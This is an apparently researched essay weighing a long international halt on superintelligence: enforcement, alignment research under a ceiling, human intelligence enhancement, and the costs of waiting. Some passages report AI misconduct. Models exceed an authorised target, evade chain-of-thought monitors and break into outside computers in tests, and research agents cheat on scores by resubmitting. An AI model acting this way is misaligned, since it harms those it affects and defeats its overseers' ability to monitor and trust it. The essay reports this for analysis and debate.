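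Instead of spying on homes, governments could forbid chipmakers to sell consumer chips that are good at training AI, and wait for the old ones to wear out. Games consoles in 2060 would be slower than they could have been, but nobody would need to read people's files. This would work only if dangerous training still needed faster chips than everyday tasks do.

### Does it take a world government?

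A worldwide ban needs an authority that can act against a country that refuses to comply, but that authority need not run schools, collect taxes or control borders. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would share the authority, which would cover only AI and the chips it needs. Bostrom likewise says that the kind of global governance his argument requires could come from strong international institutions or from one superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency.

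Countries without a seat on the council might not find this reassuring. Brazil or Nigeria could face sanctions, and in extreme cases military strikes, under rules that two other governments had written and could change without them. That is much less than a world government, but it is a large exception to the principle that states govern themselves.

### Less authoritarian than what?

Scher and colleagues concede that an abusive government could misuse central control of AI chips and records of what researchers do. But they argue that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. They think one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence built by a private company, with little public oversight and few ways to stop them from ruling permanently. A halt would give societies time to build institutions that could prevent this. To limit abuse of the halt itself,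 they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

Their comparison is strongest if developers are close to building a superintelligence that obeys its owners. One that obeyed nobody might kill everyone, but it would not make its owners dictators. If superintelligence is a century away, they greatly overestimate how much power the present course gives a handful of people, while the inspectors would have their powers from the first day.

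The claim also applies to the regime they propose, which would inspect large clusters and restrict a fairly small profession. It is plausible for that regime but would be much harder to believe of a later one that monitored every home. Barnett's argument is mainly about whether a long ban would eventually need such monitoring.

### AI as the enforcer

AI could make enforcement less intrusive. Inspectors might use a model no more capable than those of 2026 to check a company's training code, and learn only whether it contained a forbidden method, without seeing trade secrets. Bostrom describes a similar idea, "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before a surveillance system operates, and officials see only the information they need. AI companies already monitor their customers' requests for signs that somebody is trying to make a biological weapon, although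 Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive this monitoring is.

The enforcer would have difficulty with new ideas. To recognise an unfamiliar route to superintelligence, it would have to understand AI research about as well as the people it was watching. A system that good might be able to do the research itself, which is one of the capabilities the ban is supposed to prevent. But if governments froze the enforcer at a 2030 level of ability, it might not understand a method invented in 2060.

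The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques offers a partial solution. Software that only has to recognise permitted methods and flag everything else can be much less capable than software that has to judge whether a new method is dangerous. It would also flag a lot of harmless work, which might be tolerable in a few hundred data centres with inspectors on site, but not on billions of personal devices.

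A government might instead want a superintelligence to police the ban, since it could probably find every hidden project, but building one would break the ban. People would also have to trust it with enormous power, and if they knew how to make a superintelligence that trustworthy, the main reason for the ban would be gone.

Even a much weaker enforcer could remove one of the oldest limits on police states, their need for people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers to watch a country of 16 million. They were expensive, and some could have refused an order. In Bostrom's panopticon, software does most of the watching. He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could afford to monitor everyone on Earth.

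## Could alignment science mature while AI is held back?

Many supporters of a long halt, including Yudkowsky and the signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, want it to last at least until people know how to build superintelligence safely. The halt's length would depend on what counts as knowing this and on how much researchers could learn using only the AI they already had.

### What would count as mature

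The most demanding standard is a theory that predicts how a system will behave before anyone builds it, much as engineers can calculate the load that will break a bridge. During a halt, researchers could use such a theory to predict how an unusual kind of training would change a permitted model, then run the training to check the prediction. Any competent scientist could judge the results. But nobody can estimate how long it would take to develop such a theory, which might be ten years or two hundred. A theory that worked on every permitted model could also fail on a far more capable one.

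A safety case requires less. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use such arguments. Holden Karnofsky sets a similar condition in *We're not ready*, saying he would probably welcome an American moratorium on larger training runs until there was a "convincing and science-backed way of bounding the risks". Independent experts would have to decide what was convincing. They might be satisfied within a few years, because an argument can be good enough without a complete theory.

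People could estimate the risk from a long record with weaker systems, without any theory. If AI systems run for a combined n years without a catastrophe, the highest yearly failure rate that fits the record, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/n. Showing that the risk is below 0.1 percent a year would therefore take about 3,000 combined years without a catastrophe, which a hundred different models could accumulate in thirty years. Copies of one model would not count separately, because they share the same flaws. Anyone who could count incidents could judge the result, but it would apply only to systems like those in the record, and a superintelligence could have opportunities to do harm that they never had.

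### Would a halt starve the field?

Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would damage alignment research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so they need to see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

Belrose compares a pause to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They developed theories, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. She says MIRI led much of the theoretical work and has since admitted that it failed. She fears that another such period would let plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy.

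Later events support Belrose's view that researchers can learn things from capable models that they cannot learn from weaker ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on difficult problems for long periods. When staff began using it, it misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring before letting staff use it again. GPT-4 could not work alone for nearly as long, so researchers would have struggled to find the same failures in it. But the episode also counts against her optimism, because GPT-4's good behaviour did not reliably predict how its successors would behave.

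Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, also expects progress to come from repeated experiments. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he doubts that alignment is missing just one clever idea. He thinks people can't wait for AI to solve alignment, because developers keep deploying AI in higher-stakes settings. A halt on new models would not prevent such deployment unless it also limited the use of existing ones.

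People who think alignment science could advance during a halt point out how little anyone understands about existing models. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released the previous autumn. They traced some of the internal steps that led to its answers and found, for example, that the model picked a rhyming word before writing the line that would end with it. Their method gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours to analyse. Researchers could have decades of work left on this model, which was out of date within a year.

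A lesson that researchers can learn only from the newest model may also be of limited use. If they have to find new fixes for every generation of models, they can't rely on the latest fix to align a system far more capable than any they have studied. Finding more general principles might take time and thought rather than bigger models.

### What the published research suggests

The 2026 analysis *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* examines 521 AI safety papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025. A language model scored 477 of them on how much their central result depended on frontier models. It lacked enough information to score the other 44.

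| Papers and posts | Did not need frontier models | Stronger models helped | Needed frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most cited quarter | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Frontier laboratory involved | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| No frontier laboratory involved | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |
| Theory only | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A halt would affect some kinds of research much more than others. Among 104 works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, 86.5 percent did not need frontier models. A monitoring system's success is weak evidence if the model is too weak to evade it, and research on controlling and monitoring untrustworthy models depended on frontier models the most, with 8.9 percent of works needing them.

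These figures probably understate the harm from a long halt. The analysis compares each work with the best models of its own time, so a 2024 paper that used Llama 2 counts as not needing a frontier model, even though Llama 2 would not exist if AI development had halted in 2020. The share of works that did not need frontier models also fell from 88 percent before 2023 to 61 percent in 2023, after capable chatbots arrived. The data are good evidence that researchers can work a few years behind the frontier, but weak evidence about what they could do thirty years into a halt.

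The scores are also rough. The analysis's author checked ten by hand and agreed with five, although none of the disagreements were about whether a frontier model was necessary. The data omit unpublished research inside the laboratories, which may depend more on frontier models.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

A halt that began in late 2026 would leave researchers with AI that could do some of the alignment work. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* explored whether language models could help align themselves. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reported a broader test on ten problems, such as deception and flattery.

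For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents could see each other's scores before trying again. They continued for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues also used a test the agents never saw, to catch methods that only taught the model to pass the other tests.

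The leading method improved the model's score on that hidden test for all ten problems. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while humans closed 20 percent. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it.

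This kind of research could continue under a strict ceiling. Half an hour on one such chip uses less than 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the amount at which the MIRI draft treaty would require permission for training. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run. A government could freeze AI at its 2026 level and still let the agents test millions of ideas.

However, agents can improve a score only if somebody has written the test, and a superintelligence's most dangerous failures may be ones nobody has seen. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only when a model works for days, which would slow experiments. They worry that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability. A halt would help by keeping capability from racing ahead.

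The same researchers had a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to align an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65 percent on a test of alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The result is encouraging because it shows that a weaker model could help align a stronger one, but these two were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capability index. A superintelligence would presumably be much further ahead of its supervisors.

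### Harder to monitor

Newer models can behave better in tests while becoming harder to check. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that, without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

But OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Most of this evidence came from tests in which researchers told the models to evade monitoring, and the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Even so, a good test score is less reassuring when people can see less of how the model reached its decisions.

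Astra also uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing any text, so more of a model's reasoning could happen in numbers that people can't read. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

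A halt would give researchers time to understand one generation of models before the design changed again. But many of their findings might not apply to a superintelligence built later with a very different design. A government that wanted to use the findings would probably have to restrict which designs developers could use even after it lifted the halt.

### When alignment research makes AI more capable

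Alignment research can also make AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The method helped developers control their models, but it also turned text predictors into assistants that companies could sell. Belrose concludes that alignment and capability are almost inseparable.

Safety and capability can also overlap by definition. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that if a capable system is one that does what its user wants, making it safer also makes it more capable. Teaching AI to work out what people value might even require major advances in what it can understand.

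A research ban like the one in the MIRI draft would still have to separate alignment research from research that makes AI more capable. If somebody replaced the deception tests in Chen and colleagues' experiment with programming tests, the same agents could search for ways to make AI better at programming.

Some discoveries would be hard to classify even if inspectors knew the purpose of every experiment. Suppose a scientist in 2041 finds out why existing models lose track of long tasks. Her discovery could help inspectors predict when a model will fail, but also help an engineer fix the weakness. Belrose expects that safety researchers would need government approval during a pause, which would slow them much as drug regulation slows medical research. Officials would lengthen the wait for a solution to alignment if they refused too many projects, but approving too many would weaken the ceiling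 before anyone had found one.

### Keeping a field alive for decades

Frontier laboratories were involved in 36 percent of the safety works in the 2026 analysis and 52 percent of the most cited ones. Under a ban, they would still want their existing products to be reliable, but they would have little commercial reason to study systems they were not allowed to build. Governments or charities would have to fund this research instead, and talented students might prefer fields whose results would be used in their lifetimes.

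Nuclear weapons scientists in the United States have worked without their most important experiment, the test explosion, since 1992. The government has spent billions of dollars a year on supercomputers, lasers and other ways to study its weapons, but some knowledge was still lost. When it needed more of a secret material called Fogbank in the 2000s, few people who knew how to make it were left, and relearning the process took years. Weapons scientists could at least check their simulations against more than 1,000 earlier explosions, whereas alignment researchers have no data from any superintelligence.

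Old material can also yield new discoveries. No spacecraft brought rocks back from the Moon between 1976 and 2020, but in 2008 scientists using better instruments found traces of water in glass beads that astronauts had collected in the early 1970s. Better tools might likewise reveal a great deal about the models of 2026. Predicting how a superintelligence will behave is harder, because researchers would have no sample of one to study.

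Smallpox researchers have a similar problem, because they can't infect people to test a treatment. In 2018 American regulators approved the drug tecovirimat after it protected monkeys from the mpox virus and rabbits from another relative of smallpox. In 2024 a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found that it did not help people with mpox heal faster. The drug might still work against smallpox, but the animal results were a poor guide even to its effect on mpox in people.

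### Who could declare the problem solved?

A developer could assess its own system, but it would profit from a favourable answer and might miss a serious problem even if honest. After Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' computers during security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, but says it is still hard to find a model's most worrying behaviours before release.

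Independent scientists would have less to gain, but they would be assessing the same incomplete evidence. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* how a safety assessment could be convincing and wrong even if nobody sabotaged it. Researchers cannot safely give a dangerous AI the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how well the results predict its behaviour when the stakes are real. If they judge wrongly, the first sign could be the catastrophe that the assessment was supposed to rule out, whereas in most sciences later experiments would expose the mistake.

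Separate pieces of evidence can also share a hidden flaw. Suppose experts think there is a 50 percent chance that a system is secretly pursuing its own goals, and then ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. But if all ten rely on one assumption, and there is a 10 percent chance that the assumption is wrong and the studies are worthless, the probability is about 5 percent. That is roughly fifty times higher, even if researchers reported every result correctly.

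Bowkis and colleagues think these errors would be harder to catch if AI did the research. Training an AI to produce work people approve of tends to leave in the mistakes people don't notice. Reviewers might also have to assess huge amounts of work quickly, or judge arguments that no human can understand. A halt would give them more time to check, but no safe way to find out whether they were right.

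Repeated reviews also make it more likely that an unsafe system will eventually be approved. Suppose a panel has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system, and governments ask a new panel every five years. If the panels' errors are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten panels will approve it within fifty years. A government can ask again after a refusal, but may be unable to undo an approval once somebody has built a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues found their agents exploiting a similar weakness. Of the 39 confirmed cheating attempts, 26 involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

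If two panels made mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would cut the risk over fifty years to about 2.5 percent. But both panels would probably include people who had trained at the same universities and read the same papers. Under the MIRI draft, scientists could only advise the American and Chinese governments, not lift the ban themselves.

Belrose expects the decision to become a culture war with little connection to the state of the research. A party that had built its identity around the ban, for example, might reject any evidence of safety. A country whose scientists were satisfied before everyone else's might also be tempted to break out of the ban.

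*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes slowing development so that nobody has to choose when to end a halt. Developers would take five to ten years to make as much progress as they made in 2025, and would keep to that pace until they built superintelligence. If superintelligence were five years away at the 2025 pace, it would take 25 to 50 years. Alignment researchers would get slightly stronger models to study along the way. But because development would continue by default, somebody would still have to recognise which step was too dangerous to take.

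## Could restraint last until people are made more capable?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doubt that today's researchers could solve alignment even if a halt gave them decades. Yudkowsky has summed up his advice to humanity as "back off and augment". He and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development and use the time to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people can work on the problem.

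### Why more intelligence might help

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't think alignment is impossible, but researchers might get only one attempt and would have to know beforehand that their solution works. Yudkowsky and Soares think people are bad at this. They point to the alchemists, who kept believing they had learned to make gold. But Einstein worked out general relativity from a few hints, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. People one or two steps more able than Einstein might learn to notice their own wishful thinking and stop trusting plans that will fail.

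An AI could in theory do this work instead, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that any AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Enhanced people would have ordinary human brains and emotions, so they would be far easier to understand and trust.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to raise human intelligence, adds a simpler argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be quite a coincidence if the present level were the safest, so raising it probably helps. He also thinks that doing good takes more understanding than doing harm, just as healing a patient with a knife takes more knowledge than injuring one.

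The history of science gives less reason to think that brilliant people know when they are wrong. Isaac Newton, one of the most able people who ever lived, spent years on alchemy. Einstein could also test general relativity against existing measurements of Mercury's orbit, while alignment researchers have no measurements of a superintelligence. More intelligence would surely help with a hard technical problem, but it is much less certain to bring the self-knowledge that Yudkowsky and Soares are counting on.

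They themselves call the plan very uncertain and want governments to explore other options too. They also say it cannot work during a race, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment.

### What embryo selection can do

Companies already sell one form of genetic enhancement. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer one embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate its polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as intelligence. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

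The expected gain in IQ points, compared with choosing an embryo at random, is

gain = i × r × 15/√2

Here i is how far the best of n embryos should lie above the average, in standard deviations, which is about 1.54 for ten embryos. The accuracy, r, is the correlation between the score and intelligence after removing the effects of differences between families. The standard deviation of IQ is 15, and the √2 appears because siblings have half as much genetic variance as strangers. If r is 0.3, choosing among ten embryos gains about 5 points. If the score captured all the additive genetic variance (the part that comes from adding up the effects of individual variants), and this made up half of all variation in IQ, r would be 0.71 and the gain about 11.6 points.

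Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 IQ points, assuming a genetic predictor much better than any available today. Even so, they expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

Real scores do worse, partly because they also reflect family circumstances. Children in well-off families tend to do better on tests, and some variants are more common in those families without making anyone more intelligent. These variants help predict differences between strangers but are useless for choosing between siblings. *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026) reports that about half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families. The underlying study, *Polygenic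 score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence*, compared 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev calculates in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that using even the best possible score of this kind to choose among ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points. The scores available to him explained 4.9 percent of the variation in IQ, which implies a gain of less than 4 points.

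One company has since claimed a more accurate score. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, its accuracy was about 0.36, or roughly 0.45 after correcting for how imperfectly a short test measures intelligence. The company also found that its score lost only about an eighth of its predictive power within families, rather than half. But it kept its method secret because it sells the score, and one of the journal's three reviewers wanted to reject the paper unless it published the details. The company did report a similar loss within families for a score built from public data.

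| Accuracy (r) | Basis | Expected gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | The score available to Gusev | 3.6 points |
| 0.30 | Illustration | 4.9 points |
| 0.36 | The company's score, uncorrected | 5.8 points |
| 0.37 | Gusev's upper limit | 6.1 points |
| 0.45 | The company's score, corrected for imperfect tests | 7.3 points |
| 0.71 | All additive variance, if it is half of the total | 11.6 points |

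Researchers have tested these scores on people who were already alive, not on children whose parents chose them as embryos. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, advises against using such screening on its own as a routine way to choose embryos. Live Science (2026) points out that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before clinics use it, and that companies have little obligation to disclose the research behind their products.

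More embryos would not help much. *How to Make Superbabies*, by an advocate of genetic enhancement, estimates that selecting from ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by about 6 points, from a hundred by 10.5, and from two hundred by 11.5. Many couples get fewer than ten healthy embryos.

A gain of 5 IQ points is smaller than the typical difference between one person's scores on two tests taken a month apart. But if every baby gained 5 points and the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 0.14 to 0.38 percent. Only about 2.6 percent of American babies are born through IVF, however, and if only those babies gained 5 points, the number of people above 145 would rise by about 5 percent. Schools could probably find as many talented mathematicians among students who are now neglected.

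### Stronger methods

Benson-Tilsen hopes for gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, which would turn an average child into a genius or a genius into one of the best minds in the world. Repeated selection might achieve this. Scientists would choose the best embryo from a batch, turn some of its cells into eggs or sperm, combine these with eggs or sperm from another chosen embryo, and select again from the resulting embryos. *Iterated embryo selection* explains that this would fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time it takes a person to grow up.

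At an accuracy of 0.45, five rounds with ten embryos each would add at most about 37 points. The real gain would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation. A score that works for ordinary people might also predict badly for a child whose combination of genes is unlike any in the data.

The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from other cells. In 2016, Japanese scientists reported breeding mice from eggs grown entirely in the laboratory. In September 2025, a team in Oregon reported making human eggs from skin cells and fertilising them. Only about 9 percent developed into six-day embryos, all with abnormal chromosomes, and the team expected at least another decade of research before a clinical trial.

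Multiplex editing, which changes many genes at once, could avoid the need for repeated selection. In 2023 American scientists reported transplanting kidneys from pigs with 69 gene edits into monkeys. But 59 of those edits disabled copies of the same kind of virus, and the scientists had made the pigs by cloning edited cells. Raising intelligence would require edits at many different sites. Polygenic scores also often include a variant only because it is near one that affects the trait, so editing it might do nothing.

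Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. One possible method is a brain-computer interface, which connects electrodes in the brain to a computer. By late 2025 the American company Neuralink had implanted its device in about a dozen people who had lost the use of their limbs, letting them move a cursor by thinking. Making somebody better at mathematics than any human before them would go far beyond restoring a lost ability.

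In his 2026 *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen doubts that methods for enhancing adults would be faster without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Scientists can learn which genes matter by studying people who already exist, but they have no such data on altering adult brains. They would have to test each change on a volunteer and perhaps wait a year for the result, and animal experiments would reveal little about human intelligence. He admits he could easily be wrong.

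Whole brain emulation would copy a person's brain into software. In 2024 scientists published a map of the connections between the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and an emulation would need more than a map of connections. Emulation would also be a poor fit for a halt on AI, because an emulation's owner could copy it a million times or run it faster than a living brain, which might amount to building a superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation would work but would take longer than genetic methods and be very dangerous.

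### How long the halt would have to last

Children conceived in the early 2030s would be old enough to do research in the late 2050s. The table assumes that a halt begins in 2030, that enhanced people start research at 25, and that they need 20 years to solve alignment. The last column uses the earlier example of a treaty with a 1 percent chance of failing each year.

| Method | Children conceived | Research begins | Alignment solved | Length of halt | Chance the treaty lasts |
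|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of embryo selection | 2032 | 2058 | 2078 | 48 years | 62% |
| Repeated selection in the laboratory, if ready by 2042 | 2042 | 2068 | 2088 | 58 years | 56% |
| Embryo selection by two generations of parents | 2032 and 2063 | 2089 | 2109 | 79 years | 45% |

All three would need durable restraint. The quickest offers the smallest gain, five IQ points, which would not produce the researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The 2042 date is a guess. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one estimate is that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five or ten years. A more cautious commenter thinks scientists would want to see one slightly enhanced generation reach adulthood in good health before going further, and guesses that gains of even 20 to 30 points are about 50 years away.

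Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause needs a way out, and that reaching it a year sooner helps as much as making the pause last a year longer. Suppose somebody has a 5 percent chance of building dangerous AI each year. If enhanced people could end the danger after 40 years instead of 50, the total risk would fall by about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance were 10 percent, the same speedup would reduce the total risk by about 1 point.

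This is a good reason to start early, but it also shows how much the plan relies on the ban. If the chance of somebody building dangerous AI were 5 percent a year, it would add up to 87 percent over forty years. Cutting the yearly chance to 1 percent would lower the total to about 33 percent, which would help far more than finishing ten years sooner.

### Would enhanced people build AI sooner?

More capable people could also be better at building the advanced AI that the halt forbids. Benson-Tilsen lists this among the reasons to doubt his own work. Extra intelligence would help most with the search for new approaches to AI, which is also the work inspectors would find hardest to detect. Alignment might benefit less, because it is harder to divide among many people and seems to depend more on qualities that IQ tests don't measure.

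For example, suppose that 1,000 people in the world could each discover a route to superintelligence that needs no data centre, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of building it in any given year. The yearly risk is about 0.1 percent, and the ban has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century. If enhancement raises the number of such people to 10,000, the yearly risk rises to about 1 percent and the ban's chance of lasting a century falls to 37 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a handful of enhanced people could break the ban even if most were trustworthy.

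Enhancement could also loosen the rules directly if the limit on AI rose with human ability, as OpenAI has proposed.

Benson-Tilsen replies that very able people should find it easier to see the danger. If nearly everyone who was clearly more able than today's AI researchers refused to build superintelligence, the rest would find it harder to believe that the critics didn't understand the technology. Enhanced scientists might also cure diseases and make people richer, which would weaken the case for taking a risk with AI.

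Evidence from people who are already highly intelligent gives this reply only mixed support. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay points out that millions of people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. Many talented researchers are building it instead. Benson-Tilsen thinks that strategic judgement may require both high intelligence and other rare traits. If so, enhancing many people would produce more who have both. A government that believed this could begin by paying some of the existing millions to work on alignment, without waiting 25 years for enhanced children to grow up.

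### Unequal gains and unchanged values

Parents in rich countries would probably get access to enhancement first. Benson-Tilsen assumes that everybody should eventually have it, because restricting it would be unfair and hard to enforce. But the first enhanced people might form a close and very influential community that could be hard for anyone else to regulate. *Existential risk of misaligned intelligence augmentation* warns that new brain-computer technology could also take years to spread through rich countries and much longer to reach poorer ones, and that pressure to win a race could tempt even well-meaning groups to take shortcuts.

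Genetic scores also work best for the groups whose data trained them, mostly people of European descent. The company's score kept only about 66 percent of its effect among African American children and 59 percent among East Asian American children, although the East Asian American sample was small. If one superpower enhanced its scientists decades before the other, the country that fell behind might see a secret AI project as its best way to catch up.

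Intelligence is also different from wisdom. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would be much less dangerous if it also gained an adult's self-control. Selection for IQ could produce people who are better at inventing dangerous technology but no better at deciding whether to use it. Researchers have no reliable test of wisdom, so they could not select embryos for it even if everyone agreed they should.

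Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced people to have the same basic goodwill as everyone else. That would make them far safer than an alien mind, but ordinary human goodwill has not always prevented serious harm. The chemist Fritz Haber won a Nobel Prize for making ammonia from the air, which helped to feed billions of people, but he also directed Germany's first large poison gas attack.

To reduce this danger, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest enhancing people slowly, starting with those who are visibly altruistic, and putting them in an institution with good incentives. They accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab. Choosing altruistic people is easier with adults than with embryos, because a committee can interview an adult volunteer, but nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be kind or to care about alignment.

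Everyone else would also have to judge the enhanced researchers' work. Suppose in 2088 forty of them announce that they know how to build a safe superintelligence, but no ordinary scientist can follow the argument. The governments upholding the ban would have to trust them or keep waiting. This problem might not arise if the argument were a proof, because a proof can be much easier to check than to discover. But if the argument depended on judgement, officials would be in much the same position as if an AI had written it.

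### Keeping one taboo while breaking another

Under the plan, societies would have to refuse advanced AI for at least two generations while accepting genetic enhancement, which many people find disturbing. Embryo selection might need only a gradual change in attitudes, since clinics already screen embryos for serious diseases. Repeated selection and multiplex editing would go much further, and the stigma against gene-edited babies is still strong enough to keep such work out of clinics.

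Some people would support both technologies or oppose both. A voter who thinks scientists should not play God might welcome a ban on superintelligence but be horrified to learn that its purpose was to gain time for designing children. The Catholic Church, for example, rejects even ordinary IVF. And if campaigners persuaded the public to accept enhancement because its benefits outweighed its risks, they would encourage the kind of weighing that a taboo on superintelligence is supposed to prevent.

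Societies can still treat two technologies differently, as the French do with nuclear power and nuclear war. Enhancement also appeals to people for reasons unrelated to AI, because the methods for raising intelligence are almost the same as those for preventing inherited disease. Benson-Tilsen expects most of the demand to come from parents who want healthy children.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell people who dislike enhancement that the two sides can still work together to shut down frontier AI, and leave the argument over whether to ban or subsidise enhancement until the immediate danger has passed. This would make it easier to win support for a halt, but it would leave the halt without an agreed purpose. If the opponents of enhancement won the later argument, the halt would still be in force, but the more capable researchers it was meant to wait for would never arrive.

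## What would be lost by waiting?

A halt that lasted until enhanced researchers had solved alignment might run for fifty years, and billions of people would die of illness and old age in that time. If a safe superintelligence could have saved them, their deaths would be among the losses from waiting. Later generations might also lose its benefits if the halt never ended, or if a war or an engineered germ destroyed civilisation first. How long it makes sense to wait depends heavily on whose losses count.

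### People alive now

About 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose a company could launch a superintelligence today, with a probability p of killing everyone. If it waited a year, 0.75 percent of people would die first, but safety research would lower p by some amount r. The share of today's people who can expect to survive is 1 − p if the company launches now and 0.9925 × (1 − p + r) if it waits. These are equal when

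r = 0.0076 × (1 − p)

If p is small, a year's wait therefore breaks even when it cuts the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. If p is 50 percent, a cut of 0.38 points is enough, because half of those who died during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

This calculation assumes that the system is ready to launch, that a safe one would prevent every death, that waiting has no other effects, and that only people alive today count. A lag between the launch and the first cures would change little, because launching a year later would still delay the cures by a year.

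The most important assumption is that superintelligence would end ageing. Most people who die are old. If superintelligence cured their diseases but not their ageing, each might gain ten years, while the average victim of a catastrophe would lose about forty. A year's wait would then save as many years of life as it lost if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.19 percentage points.

Counted this way, a thirty-year wait is much harder to justify. At a death rate of 0.75 percent a year, about 20 percent of today's people would die, and the real share would be higher because they would be aging. Even if the wait removed the danger completely, it would break even only if the initial risk were at least 20 percent. If the initial risk were 50 percent, research would have to reduce it to about 37 percent for the wait to break even.

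### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does a more elaborate version of this calculation. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who would otherwise die, whereas critics of AI companies often compare it to Russian roulette.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A safe superintelligence would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately would then give people a higher life expectancy than never launching, as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that limit would be 33 percent.

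A government can also launch later, when the system is safer. Bostrom's simplest model of this choice implies that it should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and g is how fast research reduces the risk, about 0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year. In the model, if the risk that the system kills everyone starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is after about eight months, when the risk is still 18.6 percent.

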